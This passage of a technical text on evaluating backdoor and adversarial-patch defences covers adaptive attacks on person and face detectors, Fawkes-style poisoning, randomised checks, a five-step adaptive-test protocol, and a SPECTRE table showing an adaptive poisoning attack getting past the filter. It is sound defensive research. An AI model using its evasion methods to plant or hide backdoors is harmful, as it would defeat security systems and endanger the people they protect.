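| IDBD (removes unusually complex regions) | 25% | 51% | 70% |

An attacker who designs an outfit to beat adversarial training succeeds about three-quarters of the time, although the defence looks excellent when tested only against the first outfit. The outfit designed to beat it worked less well on the undefended network, but one designed for all three versions of the network kept the full 96% success rate there. That last outfit also succeeded at least 65% of the time against each of the nine defences, although its designers had targeted only two of them.

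Two defences that search the picture for patches gave exactly the same results as the undefended detector with every outfit, so they evidently had no effect. Several defences assume that an attack is a small patch, and a pattern covering the whole body breaks that assumption. Zhang and colleagues had already seen this with FNC in image files. A patch designed to defeat FNC became more effective as it got larger, and at one and a half times the usual width FNC no longer helped.

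Jedi, the best of the nine defences against the combined pattern in rendered images, ranked only fifth against the real clothes, which succeeded 88% of the time. Testing adaptive attacks only on image files could therefore lead an owner to choose the wrong defence. The exact percentages are uncertain because only two people wore the clothes.

These results are only an analogy for backdoors. Nobody had poisoned the detectors, and the clothes exploited weaknesses that ordinary training leaves behind. The attackers could study a finished model and its defence before printing anything, whereas a backdoor attacker has to choose the trigger before the model exists but can use an ordinary object with no strange pattern. The success rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often a sunglasses backdoor would evade a defence, but they show how misleading a test with a non-adaptive attack can be.

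### The attacker commits first

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues studied how timing affects a different kind of poisoning in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). Tools such as Fawkes slightly alter people's photographs before they post them online, so that a face-recognition company that trains on the pictures will later fail to recognise them. There is no trigger, and the "attacker" is someone protecting their privacy. Once the company has copied a photograph, that person can't change the alteration, but the company can still change how it trains. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and didn't work against a face-recognition model published in March 2021, so the company could defeat it just by waiting.

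Someone who contributes poisoned photographs is in the same position, because an owner who keeps the training data can apply a filter invented after the photographs arrived and then retrain. But waiting is riskier here, because the attacker can use the backdoor in the meantime.

A physical backdoor attacker acts twice, first by poisoning the training data and later by presenting the object to the camera. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that someone who changes their appearance to fool a finished model acts after the defender has committed to a defence, and the same is true of the backdoor attacker's second stage. By then the attacker can't change what the backdoor responds to, but can choose the day, the lighting, the angle and perhaps which of several similar pairs of sunglasses to wear. A test of a training-data filter can therefore fix the poisoned data before the defender responds, but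 a test of an input check should let the attacker choose how to present the object after the defender has set the threshold.

The attacker also gets few real attempts. A contributor learns whether the attack worked only after the owner has retrained the model and somebody has stood in front of the camera. If the owner retrains every three months, the attacker gets four attempts a year. Rehearsing at home is much easier, and slowing it down shouldn't count as robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences against adversarial examples, argues that making an attack take ten seconds to compute instead of one doesn't make a defence more robust.

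But testing an attack beforehand can mislead the attacker if the owner's network is different from the one used in the test. Dao and colleagues' altered photographs hardly ever worked on a type of network they hadn't been prepared for. To switch to another object, the attacker may also have to take new photographs of it or settle for images with the object pasted in.

Printing and cameras also limit the attacker. In an image file, an attacker can adjust single pixels until the defence's score drops below the threshold. A printed pattern loses some of that precision, and fabric sits differently on every body. Zhang and colleagues had to favour smooth patterns and allow for shifts in position. Even then, most of the defences did better when the wearer stood side-on to the camera. Evading a score that depends on fine detail should therefore be harder with a real object. But some attacks work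 without adapting to the defence. The objects that Wenger and colleagues photographed got past four defences without any attempt to evade them.

### Secrecy and randomness

Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how a system works, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle after a paper from 1883. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning but allow the defender a small secret, much as an encryption method can be public while the key is private. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and the attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also describes a realistic attacker as one who knows the network's design and the training method and can query the model.

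A secret list of candidate trigger objects only partly meets this standard. The defender can draw up a new list, but it has to consist of plausible objects, and the attacker can guess many of those. A supplier can also learn about the list by seeing which of its models the defender rejects. The secret training task in the mystery shopping test is harder to guess in advance, but the provider sees it as soon as the order arrives, and replacing it means training a new set of reference models.

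Some defences have a fixed secret. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes one against adversarial examples that uses a secret string of bits. The researchers consider an attacker who knows everything else and treats the string as random, drawn from a range of plausible distributions. If r is the secret and p(r) the attacker's estimate of how likely each value is, a simple version of this attacker replaces the score s(a) with its average:

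$$\bar s(a)=\mathbb E_{r\sim p(r)}\big[s(a,r)\big]$$

A test in which the attacker accounts for the defence's secret is fairer than one in which the attacker ignores it. The same approach covers a defence that makes a new random choice for every picture. Carlini and colleagues accept such randomness as long as the attacker knows its distribution. For instance, STRIP can blend each input with different clean pictures, and BackdoorIDS covers the squares of a picture in random order.

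Choosing checks at random helps when an attack that evades one check fails against another. Suppose an entrance system picks one of five checks at random for each visitor, and the attacker's sunglasses evade four of them. The attacker has an 80% chance of going unnoticed on a single visit, but only about an 11% chance of going unnoticed on ten visits in a row. If the sunglasses evade all five checks, the random choice adds nothing. Checks that share an assumption may well all fail against the same attack, as the defences against patches did when the pattern covered the whole body.

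A defender can therefore fairly rely on fresh randomness or private clean photographs, but not on an attacker's ignorance of the method. Being able to choose a method later is also an advantage, though an attacker can prepare for every method already published.

### A protocol for adaptive tests

A failed attack is weak evidence for a defence because a better attack may exist, and it is weaker still if the attack never broke the defence's assumption. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. Its defence assumes that a model learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones, and its adaptive attacker tries to slow that learning. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.99% of the time without the defence and 0% with it.

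The paper's explanation is that triggers optimised on one model transfer poorly to another. The poisoned examples may therefore have been slow to learn for the attacker's practice model but not for the defender's. In that case the assumption held, and the 0% doesn't show what would happen if the assumption failed. Measuring how fast the defended model learned the poisoned examples would show whether it held.

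A protocol that avoids the problem has five steps:

1. State the assumption as something measurable, such as the distance between two groups of activations, and set the false positive rate.
2. State the attacker's knowledge, access and budget.
3. Run an ordinary attack and an attack that breaks only this assumption, with the same data and network. Check that both work without the defence.
4. Measure whether the assumption really failed in the defended model, and whether the defence's other assumptions still held.
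5. Increase the violation in stages. At each stage, report the attack success rate before and after the defence, the number of poisoned examples, and how conspicuous the attack has become.

If a test breaks only one of the defence's assumptions, the testers can tell why the defence failed. If the attacker in a test of Neural Cleanse both enlarges the trigger and restricts it to certain people, either change could explain a miss. Once the testers know the effect of each change, they should let the attacker combine them, because a real attacker would.

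The last step measures how much harder the attack becomes when it has to evade the defence, rather than labelling the defence "robust" or "broken". If evading a filter lowers the attack's success rate by two percentage points, the filter offers little protection. If evasion requires ten times as many poisoned photographs, the filter could be valuable to an owner who knows every contributor and can limit how many pictures each one adds.

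Conspicuousness is the hardest of these drawbacks to measure. To test changes to the training pictures, testers can mix altered pictures with unaltered ones and ask people to find the altered ones. To test the object itself, they can ask guards who don't know about the test whether anything about a visitor seemed odd. A hat worn indoors may attract attention in one building but not in another, so the result depends on the place as well as the object.

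### An illustration with SPECTRE

The experiments by Qi and colleagues are described in enough detail to try the protocol on SPECTRE. This is only an illustration, because the trigger was digital and the researchers weren't following the protocol.

SPECTRE assumes latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples can be separated in the model's internal representations. The attacker knows this and can alter part of the training data, but cannot control the training. The ordinary attack uses a faint overlay and 150 examples with the attacker's label. The adaptive version changes how the overlay appears in the training pictures and adds more poisoned examples that weaken the overlay's link with the target label.

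| Attack | Extra examples | Success without a defence | Labelled examples removed | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Adaptive | 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Adaptive | 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| Adaptive | 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| Adaptive | 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive | 200 | 74.1% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| Adaptive | 450 | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

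"Labelled examples" here means the 150 with the attacker's label. SPECTRE removed at most 0.5% of the clean pictures in every row, so changes in false alarms don't distort the comparison.

The assumption failed, as the silhouette score fell from 0.26 for the ordinary attack to 0.11 for the adaptive one with 150 extra examples. The labelled examples still made up only about 3% of the target class, so the filter didn't fail for the reason that probably defeated Spectral Signatures on the ten volunteers' faces.

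Adding 150 extra examples to evade the defence doubles the number of poisoned examples to 300, or 0.6% of CIFAR-10, and lowers the attack's success rate before the defence by 12.5 percentage points. These drawbacks are small compared with the gain in success after the defence, which rises from about 6% to 69%. Adding still more examples eventually weakens the backdoor itself. The figures are averages of three runs, and in two rows the attack succeeds more often after the defence than before it, so differences of a few points may be chance. The table does not measure conspicuousness, so the last step remains incomplete.

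Hiding a backdoor from the defence could be harder with a physical trigger. Qi and colleagues found that their attacks became much easier to detect when the number of labelled examples reached about 1,000, or 2% of the dataset. In the study of ten faces, a reliable attack needed a far larger share than that, so an attacker using a real object might be unable to make a backdoor both reliable and hard to detect. Adjusting how the trigger appears in every training picture is also much more laborious with a pair of sunglasses than with an overlay.

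On the other hand, photographs of honest employees in sunglasses might partly replace the extra examples, with no effort from the attacker. To find out which effect is larger, testers could photograph a group of people with and without the trigger object, taking enough clean pictures of the target to keep the poisoned ones in the minority. They could then independently vary the number of poisoned photographs and the number of photographs of honest employees in sunglasses. If SPECTRE detected the backdoor only when no honest employee wore sunglasses, it would be of little use at a real entrance.
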